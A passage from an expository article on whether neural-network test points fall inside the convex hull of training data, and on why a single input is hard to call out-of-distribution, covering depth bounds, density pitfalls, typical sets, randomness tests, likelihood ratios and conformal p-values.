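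A neural network converts each image into an embedding, and test points might lie inside the hull there even if they lie outside it in pixel space. To check this, Balestriero and colleagues used ResNet18, an image-recognition network that represents each image by 512 numbers before classifying it. They selected 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and tested whether the test images lay inside the hull of the training images in the resulting space. They did the same with an untrained ResNet18 and with random linear projections of the pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull for each number of dimensions.

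| Dataset (training images) | Random projection | Untrained ResNet18 | Pretrained ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (50,000) | 83, 12, 0 | 94, 21, 0 | 95, 52, 14 |
| CIFAR (50,000) | 89, 41, 15 | 88, 23, 0 | 92, 21, 0 |
| ImageNet (1 million) | 81, 48, 22 | 91, 30, 3 | 90, 26, 1 |

For ImageNet and the pretrained network, the share fell from 90% to 26% to 1%. As with patches, the share for all 512 numbers can't be higher than the average for a random 30 of them. Training the network made no consistent difference. It raised the share for MNIST in 20 and 30 dimensions and slightly lowered it for ImageNet. The two MNIST figures have wide margins of 17 and 12 percentage points.

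### Why a typical point is hard to enclose

The chance that the hull encloses a point depends heavily on where the point is. The centre of a symmetric distribution is the easiest point to enclose. It lies outside the hull only if all n training points are on one side of some hyperplane through it. Because the distribution is symmetric, reflecting any of the training points through the centre gives an equally likely dataset, and there are 2ⁿ such patterns of reflections. The probability that the centre lies outside the hull is the fraction of these patterns that put all the points on one side of a hyperplane through it.

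For each training point, draw the hyperplane through the centre that is perpendicular to the line from the centre to the point. These n hyperplanes cut the space into regions. All directions within a region have the same training points in front of them and the same ones behind them, so each region corresponds to one pattern of reflections that brings every point to the front. In d dimensions the number of regions is 2 × [C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1)], where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n − 1. Dividing by 2ⁿ gives the probability that the centre is outside the hull. The mathematician J. G. Wendel published the result in 1963, and Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, state it as

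P(centre inside) = 1 − [C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

This is also the probability of getting at least d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. When n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so either heads or tails must come up at least d times, but not both. The two are equally likely, so the probability is 1/2. In 30 dimensions, 60 points therefore enclose the centre half of the time, and 100 points do so more than 99.9% of the time. In two dimensions, the formula gives n/2ⁿ⁻¹ as the chance that all the vehicles on the ring road are on one half of it.

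Most fresh draws are far from the centre, though, and the relevant quantity for them is Tukey depth, also called halfspace depth. A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, including the hyperplane itself. A point's depth α is the smallest probability that the distribution assigns to any half-space containing it. The centre of a symmetric continuous distribution has depth 1/2, and depth falls towards the edges.

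A training set can enclose a point only if every half-space containing that point also contains at least one training point. For a half-space with probability α, the chance that n training points include at least one in it is at most nα. So with fewer than 1/(2α) training points, the chance of enclosing the point is below one half. Hayakawa and colleagues prove limits in both directions. If N is the smallest training set that encloses the point with probability at least 1/2, then for every distribution

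1/2 ≤ αN ≤ 3d + 1.

At the centre, α = 1/2 and N = 2d, so αN = d, which is within these limits.

For a standard Gaussian, a point at distance r from the centre has depth P(Z > r), where Z is a standard normal variable. The squared distance of a new draw is the sum of its d squared coordinates, which each average 1, so a typical draw lies about √d from the centre. The table gives the depth of such a draw and the resulting limits on N.

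| Dimensions | Distance √d | Depth α | 1/α | Limits on N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,300 | 640 to 40,000 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 260,000 | 130,000 to 16 million |
| 30 | 5.48 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 46 million | 23 million to 4.2 billion |

The limits are wide because they must hold for every distribution, so 1/α is only a rough guide to the sample size. It still works well in the small simulations. In seven dimensions, for example, 1/α is about 245, close to the 250 points Ruis read from the figure.

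The calculation also fits the ImageNet results for the pretrained network. A million training images is far above the upper limit in 10 dimensions, where 90% of test images were inside the hull. It is between the limits in 20 dimensions, where 26% were inside, and far below the lower limit in 30, where 1% were. In 30 dimensions, a Gaussian draw at the typical distance has at most a 2.2% chance of lying inside the hull of a million training points. Balestriero and colleagues remark that embedded images behave more like Gaussian data than raw pixels do.

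The random projections of CIFAR don't fit a Gaussian model. In 30 dimensions, 50,000 Gaussian training points can enclose at most about 6% of new draws, averaged over all their possible distances from the centre, but the measured share was 15%. Stretching or rotating a Gaussian doesn't change hull membership, so no Gaussian with variation in all 30 dimensions could produce this result. Differences in contrast between images may explain it, because low-contrast images would gather near the centre, where high-contrast images further out could enclose them.

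### A theorem about a different event

Balestriero and colleagues support their claim with a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi, which they state for N training points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it.

Bárány and Füredi's paper, *On the Shape of the Convex Hull of Random Points*, concerns a different event, in which all N points are corners of their own hull. This event, called convex position, is almost certain when N is well below 2^(d/2) and almost impossible when N is well above it, ignoring factors that are powers of d.

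A rough calculation shows why the threshold for convex position is 2^(d/2). In a ball of radius 1, the fraction of the volume within distance r of the centre is r^d, and the fraction beyond a flat cut at distance r is roughly (1 − r²)^(d/2). At r = 1/√2, both are about 2^(−d/2). So among 2^(d/2) random points, about one lies within 1/√2 of the centre, and about one lies beyond a given cut at that distance. This is roughly the sample size at which a point first falls inside the convex hull of the others.

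A sample this large can have one point enclosed by the others while its hull is still unlikely to contain the next draw. By Efron's identity, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull equals the expected share of enclosed points in a sample with one more point. At this sample size, that share is only about 2^(−d/2). The restated theorem is therefore right that the probability tends to 0 below its threshold, but wrong that it tends to 1 above it.

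The threshold for one new point in a ball is much higher. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that the sample size N must grow faster than exponentially in the dimension d, roughly as d^(d/2), before the hull fills most of the ball. For uniform data, the expected fraction of the volume that the hull fills is the probability that a new point lies inside it. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows exactly how this fraction changes near the threshold. If N grows as (d/(2x))^(d/2) for a fixed positive x, the fraction tends to e^(−x). This limit is one half when x = ln 2, or N is about (d/1.39)^(d/2).

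For Gaussian data, the 2018 paper gives a threshold of about e^(d/2). This agrees with the depth calculation, because P(Z > √d) is about e^(−d/2)/√(2πd). At d = 100, the restated theorem implies that about 10¹³ training points are enough for interpolation, whereas the formulas for one new point give about 5 × 10²¹ for Gaussian data and about 10⁹³ for the ball. These figures are approximate because the formulas describe limits as d grows, but the correction clearly strengthens the claim that interpolation is rare in high dimensions.

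Ruis's post quotes the theorem for Gaussian data instead of points in a ball, but the theorem fails for Gaussian data too. In seven dimensions its threshold is 1.6 points, while the simulated threshold is about 250. The gap widens as the dimension d increases, because e^(d/2) grows faster than 2^(d/2).

### When a different distribution is easier to enclose

A change of distribution can make interpolation much more common. Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian in 30 dimensions, and the test data follow a Gaussian with the same centre and half the spread. A typical test point then lies about 2.74 from the centre and has a depth α of about 0.0031 in the training distribution. Hayakawa and colleagues prove that 3d/α training points enclose a point of depth α in d dimensions with probability above 1 − 1/2^d. Here 3d/α is about 29,000, so 50,000 training points almost certainly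 enclose a typical test point, even though it is OOD. The same 50,000 points have at most about a 0.1% chance of enclosing a typical new point from the training distribution. Treating points outside the hull as OOD would therefore almost always misclassify typical points from both distributions.

The cube gives an even clearer example. Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid showed, as Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues describe, that if the training points are random corners of a d-dimensional cube, their hull fills nearly all of the cube once there are more than about 1.21^d of them. A new point drawn uniformly from the cube is then almost certainly an interpolation, even though it comes from a different distribution than the training points. A new random corner comes from the training distribution but is an extrapolation unless it repeats a training point.

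### How far outside are test images?

The share of test points outside the convex hull doesn't show how much extrapolation a task requires. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) measured the distance from test images to the hull of the training set for MNIST and CIFAR-10. All the test images in both datasets were outside the hull.

The diameter of the CIFAR-10 hull, the largest distance between any two training images, is 13,621 in pixel units. The farthest test image was about 3,500 from the hull, which Yousefzadeh gives as about 27% of the diameter. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* gives the full range of distances as 1% to 27% of the diameter.

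Yousefzadeh describes this as a moderate degree of extrapolation, but it seems larger when compared with the average distance between training images instead of the diameter. The diameter is the distance between the two most dissimilar training images, while the average distance between two training images is 4,838. The farthest test image's distance from the hull is about 72% of that average. However, Yousefzadeh found that random points would be much farther from the hull than real test images, so the training and test images are clearly related.

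The point in the hull nearest to a test image usually combines only a few training images, 26 in one example. Moving the test image to this point visibly changes the object in it, so the distance reflects more than faint noise. Distances to hulls can be enough to classify simple images. Yousefzadeh cites earlier work that reduced MNIST images to 100 dimensions and measured the distance from each test image to the separate hull of each digit's training images. Classifying by these distances gave the correct digit for more than 98.5% of test images.

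Yousefzadeh distinguishes this kind of extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation to an unrelated task. A model trained to classify shoes may extrapolate successfully to new shoes, but nobody would expect it to find tumours in liver scans. Hull membership doesn't separate these cases, since both the new shoes and the scans lie outside the hull.

### Why studies of embeddings disagree

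Yousefzadeh also tested the internal layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10. All the test images were still outside the hull in the last hidden layer, which had 64 dimensions. Yousefzadeh concluded that there was no trace of a low-dimensional space in which the network interpolates.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking for such a space directly. Bonnasse-Gahot trained several networks, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and then trained an autoencoder on that layer's activity. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. To check that the compression kept the relevant information, Bonnasse-Gahot replaced the original activity with the reconstruction and measured whether the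 classifier was still as accurate.

Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the accuracy, and better networks needed fewer. In these compressed spaces, almost all test points lay inside the hull, which Bonnasse-Gahot accepts isn't true of the 128-unit layer itself. With 16 numbers, about half lay inside.

The paper shows with a simple example how both results can hold. Suppose two artificial neurons respond to a single quantity, each most strongly at a different value, and the training set consists of two values of that quantity. Every test value between them is an interpolation. But if we plot one neuron's response against the other's, the test values trace a curve between the two training points. The hull is the straight line joining those points, so all the test values now lie outside it. The same thing happens on the ring road when we use map coordinates instead of distance along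 the road. Yousefzadeh's result in 64 dimensions therefore can't rule out a curved low-dimensional space inside the layer.

The number of dimensions alone could explain most of the difference between the studies. For Gaussian data in 8 dimensions, a typical draw has a depth α of 0.0023, and about 11,000 training points are enough for at least an even chance of enclosing it. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have several times that many. In 16 dimensions, 1/α is about 32,000, which is close to the size of these training sets, and about half of the test points were inside. In 64 dimensions, 1/α is about 10¹⁵. We would therefore expect most test points to lie inside the hull of an eight-dimensional code for ordinary data of that size, whether or not the network works by interpolation.

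Balestriero and colleagues showed that compressing data into fewer dimensions can create interpolation that wasn't there before. They took all the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where every point is outside the hull of the others, and plotted them in two dimensions with eight popular methods. Many corners then appeared to lie among the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this problem, because it shows that the compressed representation contains the information the classifier needs. But many different representations could pass the check, and a nonlinear change from one to another can move points into or out of the hull.

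The choice of layer also limits what the result can show. By the last hidden layer, the network has already sorted the images into clusters by category, so it has mostly recognised a new image of a cat if that image lands among the training cats there. We can't infer from interpolation in that layer that the earlier layers, which turned pixels into clusters, also interpolated.

### What predicts errors

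When nearly all test points are outside the hull, membership can't predict which ones a model will get wrong, because the points it gets right are almost all outside too. This rules out the hull as a warning signal for raw images, but membership may still be useful in spaces where some points are inside and others outside.

Hull membership is also likely to be an unreliable predictor of errors in general, because the hull test gives every feature equal importance and a good model doesn't. Suppose someone adds 100 columns of random noise to a table with two useful features and a few thousand rows. Almost every new row will then lie outside the hull, but a model that ignores the noise will make the same predictions and errors as before.

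An experiment in *Extrapolation Frameworks* shows that moving a point into the hull can make predictions much worse. All the original CIFAR-10 test images were outside the hull, and a network classified more than 90% of them correctly. When the researchers replaced each image with the nearest point in the hull, accuracy fell to 33%. The replacements count as interpolations, but they are blurry mixtures that the training distribution would hardly ever produce. *Extrapolation Frameworks* notes that people would also struggle to classify most of them, so the original labels may no longer fit some of the images counted as errors.

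Bonnasse-Gahot compared hull membership more directly with distance to the nearest training point, using the 16-dimensional codes because about half of the test points were inside the hull. Points inside the hull tended to be closer to the training set, so the analysis separated the two effects with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a correct answer when the others are held fixed.

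Distance from the training data was the main predictor of errors. Test points close to a training point were more likely to be classified correctly, whether they were inside or outside the hull. Being inside the hull also helped for one set of MNIST networks, but not consistently across the other networks and datasets. The link between distance and accuracy was stronger in better networks. The exception was a set of simple networks that performed poorly on CIFAR-10, where some of the distance measures gave different results.

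Bonnasse-Gahot takes this as evidence that the networks interpolate, meaning that they succeed near known examples and fail away from them. Balestriero and colleagues use "interpolation" only for points inside the convex hull, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both reject hull membership as an explanation of accuracy, and Balestriero and colleagues call for a geometric definition that better matches generalisation.

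The correlation between distance and error is measured in a space that training shaped to separate categories. An image that looks partly like a cat and partly like a dog may land between the two clusters, far from any training point, and the network may misclassify it because it is ambiguous rather than new. The study also measures the distance to the nearest training point of the correct category, but this can't be used to predict errors in practice because computing it requires knowing that category.

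Distance from the hull differs from distance to the nearest training point, and some evidence suggests that it matters too. *Extrapolation Frameworks* describes 2020 work by Webb and colleagues, who tested networks on sequences of simple shapes that varied in size, brightness and position. The networks tended to extrapolate less well as distance from the training hull increased. This distance can therefore be informative even when knowing only whether a point lies outside the hull is not.

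Distance from the hull still depends on the coordinates. Moving a cat within a photograph changes many pixels but not what the photograph shows. In pixel space, the CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the hull were mostly very white or very black, because those are the extreme pixel values. *Extrapolation Frameworks* suggests that the farthest images in the network's last hidden layer may lack similar examples in the training set. Distance in that layer is therefore more likely to reflect a meaningful difference, but it also depends on which differences the network has learned to discard.

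Local density is closely related to the distance to the nearest training point. If the training distribution has density p at a point in k dimensions, a small ball of radius r around that point contains on average n × p × V × rᵏ of the n training points, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The distance to the nearest training point is therefore usually proportional to (n × p)^(−1/k). A hundredfold drop in density makes this distance ten times longer in two dimensions but only about a third longer in 16. In 16 dimensions, small differences in distance can therefore correspond to very large differences in density. Bonnasse-Gahot's results are consistent with density predicting errors, but the study measured distances and didn't test density separately.

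## Why is it hard to call a single point out-of-distribution?

Whether an input is OOD depends on the process that produced it, whereas distance and density describe where it lies relative to the training data. Several processes can usually produce the same input, so inspecting it rarely reveals which one did. Researchers have proposed several ways to address this, but each needs either an extra assumption or more than one input.

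### What one point can show

Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a foreign process, meaning any process other than the one that produced the training data, follows a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and the same standard deviation. Both distributions have positive density at every number, so either could have produced any value we observe. At 2, the foreign density is about 2.4 times the training density, so a value of 2 is only weak evidence that the point came from the foreign process.

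The training distribution can't produce a point outside its support, so such a point must come from a different distribution. But nobody knows the support, and data alone can't show that a point lies outside it. Suppose the training process produces a certain input once in a million draws. A training set of 1,000 inputs will miss it 99.9% of the time, and will then look just like a training set from a process that never produces it. Ruling out an input requires outside knowledge, such as the fact that no adult is 17 metres tall.

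Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) state in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that if the supports of two distributions overlap, every test for telling them apart sometimes makes errors. This holds when both have positive density in a shared region, but overlapping supports alone aren't enough. Suppose the training data follow a two-dimensional bell curve and a second process produces only points whose two coordinates are equal. All these points lie in the training support, but the training distribution produces equal coordinates with probability zero. A test for equal coordinates would therefore make no errors, though only someone who already suspected this second process would think of using it.

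A sample of several points gives much stronger evidence than a single point. The power of a test is the probability that it flags foreign data. Suppose the familiar data follow N(0, 1) and the foreign data follow N(0.5, 1). At a false alarm rate of 5%, the most powerful test flags a single value if it is above 1.645, but it catches only about 13% of foreign values. With several values from the same source, we can test their average instead.

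| Number of values | Flag if the average is above | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.520 | 47% |
| 25 | 0.329 | 80% |
| 100 | 0.164 | over 99.9% |

The power rises because the average of n values has a standard deviation of 1/√n. A shift of 0.5 is half a standard deviation for one value but five for the average of 100. The calculation assumes that all 100 values come from the same distribution. If only one comes from the shifted distribution, the expected average rises by 0.005, and the test is almost useless.

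No test on a single point works against every foreign process. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any score computed from the training density, some foreign distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the training data. The test then flags foreign inputs no more often than ordinary ones. In their example, the training data follow a two-dimensional bell curve whose density depends only on distance from the centre. The foreign process draws points from the same curve but flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the coordinates have opposite signs. Its points fall in only two of the four quadrants, but their distances from the centre have the same distribution as the training data, so a test based on density can't detect the change.

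For a given test, we can construct a distribution that differs from the training distribution but is never flagged. Suppose the test flags 1% of draws from the training distribution. If we discard those draws, the rest follow this different distribution, and the test flags none of them.

### Why low density is not the answer

Low density under a model of the training distribution is an unreliable test for out-of-distribution inputs, because the model can assign high density to inputs unlike its training data. The test seemed practical for images because many deep generative models, neural networks that learn to produce new examples like their training data, also assign a density to any image. But the results were often the opposite of what researchers expected. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses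 a model called Glow that was trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to its own training images.

A point can have a high probability under one distribution and still have come from another. Suppose every die in a casino is loaded to roll a six with probability 0.58 and each other face with probability 0.084. The most probable sequence of 100 rolls is 100 sixes, with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. A typical sequence contains about 58 sixes, and each sequence with exactly 58 is (0.58/0.084)⁴², or about 10³⁵, times less likely than 100 sixes. But anyone who saw 100 sixes would suspect that someone had switched the die.

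Typical results are common only because there are so many of them. About 6 × 10⁵⁷ sequences contain exactly 58 sixes, with a combined probability of about 8%, while only one sequence is all sixes. But this doesn't fully explain the suspicion, because every individual sequence is extremely improbable.

The suspicion also depends on having another explanation. A die that always lands on six would produce the sequence with certainty. Even if only one die in a million were like that, the odds after 100 sixes would be more than 10¹⁷ to 1 that this was such a die. Vitányi's *Randomness* quotes a similar argument from Pierre-Simon Laplace. If letters on a table spell "Constantinople", we conclude that somebody arranged them. That arrangement is no less possible than any other, but because the word exists, a person is a much more probable cause than chance.

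The same thing happens with continuous data in many dimensions. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, a typical draw is about 10 from the centre, where the density is about 5 × 10²¹ times lower than at the centre. But about 95% of draws fall between 8.6 and 11.4 from the centre, and only about one in 10¹⁵ falls within 5. The density falls as e^(−r²/2) with distance r, but the volume of a thin shell at r grows as r⁹⁹, and their product peaks near r = 10. An input exactly at the centre would therefore be very surprising, even though the density is highest there. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, whose samples never look like the grey image.

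Density can fail to identify out-of-distribution data even in one dimension. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, compare training data from N(0, 1) with out-of-distribution data from N(0, ε²), where ε is small. The average log density under the training distribution is −½ log 2π − ½ for the training data and −½ log 2π − ε²/2 for the out-of-distribution data, so the out-of-distribution data score higher on average.

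With ε = 0.1, flagging the 5% of ordinary data with the lowest density means flagging values beyond ±1.96, which catches practically no foreign data. The best test with the same false alarm rate flags values within about 0.063 of zero, where the training density is highest, and catches about 47% of the foreign data.

Zhang and Wischik conclude that low density is a reasonable way to find outliers, but that finding outliers isn't the same task as OOD detection. An outlier is unusual for the training distribution, whatever produced it, whereas an OOD input comes from a different distribution and may look ordinary. A draw from a rare part of the training distribution can therefore be an outlier without being OOD.

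### Densities depend on the coordinates

Stretching or compressing the coordinates changes a density, just as changing units does. Stretching a region lowers its density, and compressing it raises the density. If f is an invertible change of coordinates for a single feature, the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by the absolute value of the slope of f at x.

Recording the same data on a different scale can reverse which of two points has the higher density. Suppose waiting times in minutes have the density e⁻ˣ. The density is 0.99 at x = 0.01 and 0.37 at x = 1, so the shorter wait seems more normal. If we record the natural logarithm of the waiting time instead, each density is multiplied by x, which gives 0.0099 and 0.37. Now the shorter wait seems far less normal, although the waits haven't changed.

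Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that if a distribution has positive density everywhere, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density at each point equal almost any positive score chosen for it. Another change of coordinates makes the density the same everywhere, so it can't separate any points. With at least two features, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, so learning features that follow a standard Gaussian doesn't determine which points have low density.

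They argue that, given perfect knowledge of the distribution, a good method should reach the same verdict in any coordinates, because an invertible change loses no information about the object. Density thresholds fail this requirement even in the usual coordinates for colour. In one of their examples, about 0.1% of pixels are white, 0.01% are a certain dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. The white pixels stand out to a viewer, but a density threshold flags only the grey ones. The black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as the white ones but occupy 1,000 times the volume of colour space, so the two groups have the same density. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities it reports imply 1/1001.)

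Zhang and colleagues object that a change of coordinates can't move an out-of-support point into the support. They think it reasonable to assume that the CIFAR-10 and SVHN distributions have separate supports, because nobody would expect the process behind CIFAR-10 to produce a house number, however many images it made. If so, the true density at a house number is zero, and any positive density a model assigns there is an error.

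They also show that a tiny error can make a model assign higher probability to foreign images than to genuine ones. Suppose the training distribution gives equal probability to a million images, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 foreign images. Each foreign image then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, while each genuine one has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. Yet the model's average log likelihood on genuine images is only 0.01 below the best possible, and only about 1% of the images it generates would be foreign.

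Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap. But if the noise is slight and the two kinds of image are far apart, the true density in pixel coordinates would still be much lower at images of house numbers. Noise alone doesn't explain why Glow assigns them higher density. Zhang and colleagues' explanation avoids this difficulty, but it depends on an assumption about supports that they acknowledge cannot be tested.

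### Typical sets

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking whether an input's density is typical instead of whether it is high. The entropy of a distribution is the average of −log p over its draws, where p is the probability or density of a draw. A sequence of draws belongs to the typical set if its average −log p is within a chosen margin of the entropy. For the loaded dice, the entropy is about 1.36 per roll, but 100 sixes average only 0.54 per roll, so they fall outside the typical set. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian, the typical set is a shell at a distance of around 10 from the centre, which excludes the centre itself.

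Their test averages −log p over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if the result is too far from the average for the training set. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out data. The table shows how often the test flagged batches from other datasets with Glow models, where false alarm rates were 1% to 2%. Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

| Training data | Foreign data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
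|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The results improve with batch size for the same reason as in the bell-curve example, and they depend on the same assumption that the whole batch comes from one source. Larger batches don't always help, though. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on photographs of celebrities' faces and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the average for the CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average for new faces. No threshold on the distance from the training average could reliably flag the CIFAR images without also flagging the new faces.

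Using typicality for single inputs requires −log p for individual draws to cluster tightly around the entropy. It does for a high-dimensional Gaussian with independent features, because −log p is then a sum of many independent terms. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) noted that such clustering results exist only for special kinds of distribution, which exclude those in many practical applications. It concluded that nobody had yet applied typicality successfully to single inputs from general distributions.

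Zhang and colleagues also argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. If each entry in a sequence of 100 zeros and ones is independently a one with probability 75%, the typical set excludes the all-ones sequence, although that sequence is the most probable. Replacing one of the set's sequences that has 75 ones with the all-ones sequence would keep the set the same size and slightly raise its total probability. Small size and high probability therefore can't justify excluding the all-ones sequence. The typical set's distinguishing feature is that its members are almost equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why OOD detection should need this property.

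The typical set can also include obviously suspicious sequences. In the casino, 58 sixes in a row followed by 42 ones has the same probability as any other sequence with 58 sixes, so it passes the typicality test perfectly. But no player would believe the casino's usual die produced it.

### Choosing a test before seeing the point

A test based on the longest run of identical rolls would catch that sequence. But if we can choose the test after seeing the data, then for any sequence we can find a test that it fails. For example, we could use a test that rejects only the exact sequence we just saw, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁹. Every point belongs to some rare set, so belonging to one means little unless we chose the set in advance.

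Vitányi makes the same point with a bet. Someone claims to have a fair coin and tosses 100 heads in a row. When we object, they answer that every sequence of 100 tosses is equally likely and that one of them had to happen. According to Vitányi, probability theory gives no basis for challenging the result afterwards. We could have protected ourselves only by placing a side bet on 100 heads beforehand.

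Choosing a test in advance makes the false alarm rate meaningful, but it requires guessing which kinds of oddity will matter. Using many tests only partly solves this. With 20 independent tests that each have a 5% false alarm rate, an ordinary input fails at least one of them 64% of the time. Lowering each rate to 0.25% brings the overall rate back to about 5%, but it also reduces each test's power. For a single value from N(0.5, 1), the power of the earlier test falls from 13% to about 1%.

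In theory, one test can combine all the tests that a computer could carry out. Mathematicians first tried to define an infinite sequence as random if it has every property that holds with probability one, but no sequence does, because each lacks the property of being different from that particular sequence. Per Martin-Löf solved this problem in 1966 by allowing only tests that a program can carry out. Since there are only countably many programs, almost every sequence passes all of their tests.

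*Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) defines a Martin-Löf test as a list of sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, where a program can describe every set and Uₙ has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to all the sets. Martin-Löf proved that a single universal test can replace all the others, as *Randomness and imprecision* (2023) recounts. One way to construct it is to number the tests 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the nth set of the universal test be the union of the (n + 1)th set of test 1, the (n + 2)th set of test 2, and so on. The probability of this union is at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + …, which equals 2⁻ⁿ, as the definition requires. A sequence that fails one of the original tests belongs to all of that test's sets, so it fails the universal test too.

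Nobody can use the universal test as a practical detector. *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness* (2014) explains that no algorithm can construct it in usable form. A program can keep searching for patterns and report those it finds, but it can never confirm that none remain.

For finite data, *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines a universal test as one that detects at least as much non-randomness as any other test, up to a constant. With a short input, that constant can be larger than the effect we want to detect. The test also requires us to specify the training distribution, which in practice we don't know. If the data passed, we would learn only that they are typical of that distribution, and data from a different process can also be typical of it.

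Vitányi describes a related comparison between chance and a simple cause. A fair coin produces a given sequence of n tosses with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If a program of m bits can print the sequence, a computer running randomly chosen programs produces it with probability at least 2⁻ᵐ. If a 50-bit program can print 1,000 heads, the computer is at least 2⁹⁵⁰ times as likely as the coin to produce them. This comparison explains why regular sequences look suspicious, but it requires specifying a second process that could have produced them.

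### Likelihood ratios need an alternative

The likelihood ratio, the foreign density at a point divided by the training density, makes this comparison for any two distributions. Zhang and Wischik recommend it because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false alarm rate has more power than one that flags points with a high ratio. The earlier tests for N(0.5, 1) and N(0, 0.1²) are both likelihood ratio tests.

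Likelihood ratios also don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that an invertible change of coordinates multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

To call a point out-of-distribution, we have to specify the foreign distribution it might have come from instead. Thresholding the training density also requires this choice, because it is equivalent to a likelihood ratio test with a constant foreign density. A constant density means that foreign inputs are spread evenly over the input space, but whether they are spread evenly depends on the coordinates. For instance, a distribution that is uniform in minutes isn't uniform in the logarithm of minutes. A density threshold can therefore classify the same point differently when the coordinates change.

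Zhang and Wischik show that many OOD detectors contain a substitute for the foreign distribution, though their designers don't always present it that way. Some detectors use a large collection of general images. Others use copies of the training images, altered to preserve the background but destroy the object. Another approach gives an image that compresses to L bits a foreign probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so to count as in-distribution, an image must be more probable than its simplicity alone would explain. Detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty also contain such a substitute.

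A detector can fail if it is designed for the wrong foreign distribution. The best test for an upward shift to N(0.5, 1) catches 13% of values from that distribution, but only 1.6% of values from N(−0.5, 1), which is below its 5% false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors makes sense only after people agree which foreign distributions matter.

The best test for out-of-distribution points depends on both the training distribution and the distribution of the foreign data, so a perfect model of the training distribution isn't necessarily the best detector. Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true source of the data, then trained a second Glow on 40,000 images sampled from it. The second model was less accurate, but it gave a randomly chosen generated image a higher density than a randomly chosen celebrity face 98% of the time, compared with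 96% for the true density. Its errors happened to lower the densities of the faces more than those of the generated images, but there's no reason to expect errors to help with other foreign data.

### Conformal p-values control false alarms

It is possible to control false alarms without knowing either distribution. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with any score that is lower for more unusual inputs. They fit the score on one part of the available data and compute it for n other inputs, called the calibration set. The p-value of a new input is

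p = (1 + number of calibration inputs with a score as low or lower) / (n + 1).

For example, if four of 999 calibration inputs score as low as the new one or lower, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Bates and colleagues prove that the chance of an ordinary input getting a p-value of t or less is at most t. This follows from applying to the scores the same rank argument that gives the probability of falling outside a sample's range. The result requires neither a model of the training distribution nor a good score.

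The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the false alarm rate for a particular set can be higher than the threshold. With 99 calibration inputs and a 5% threshold, the false alarm rate averages 5% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. These stricter p-values sometimes have less power to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

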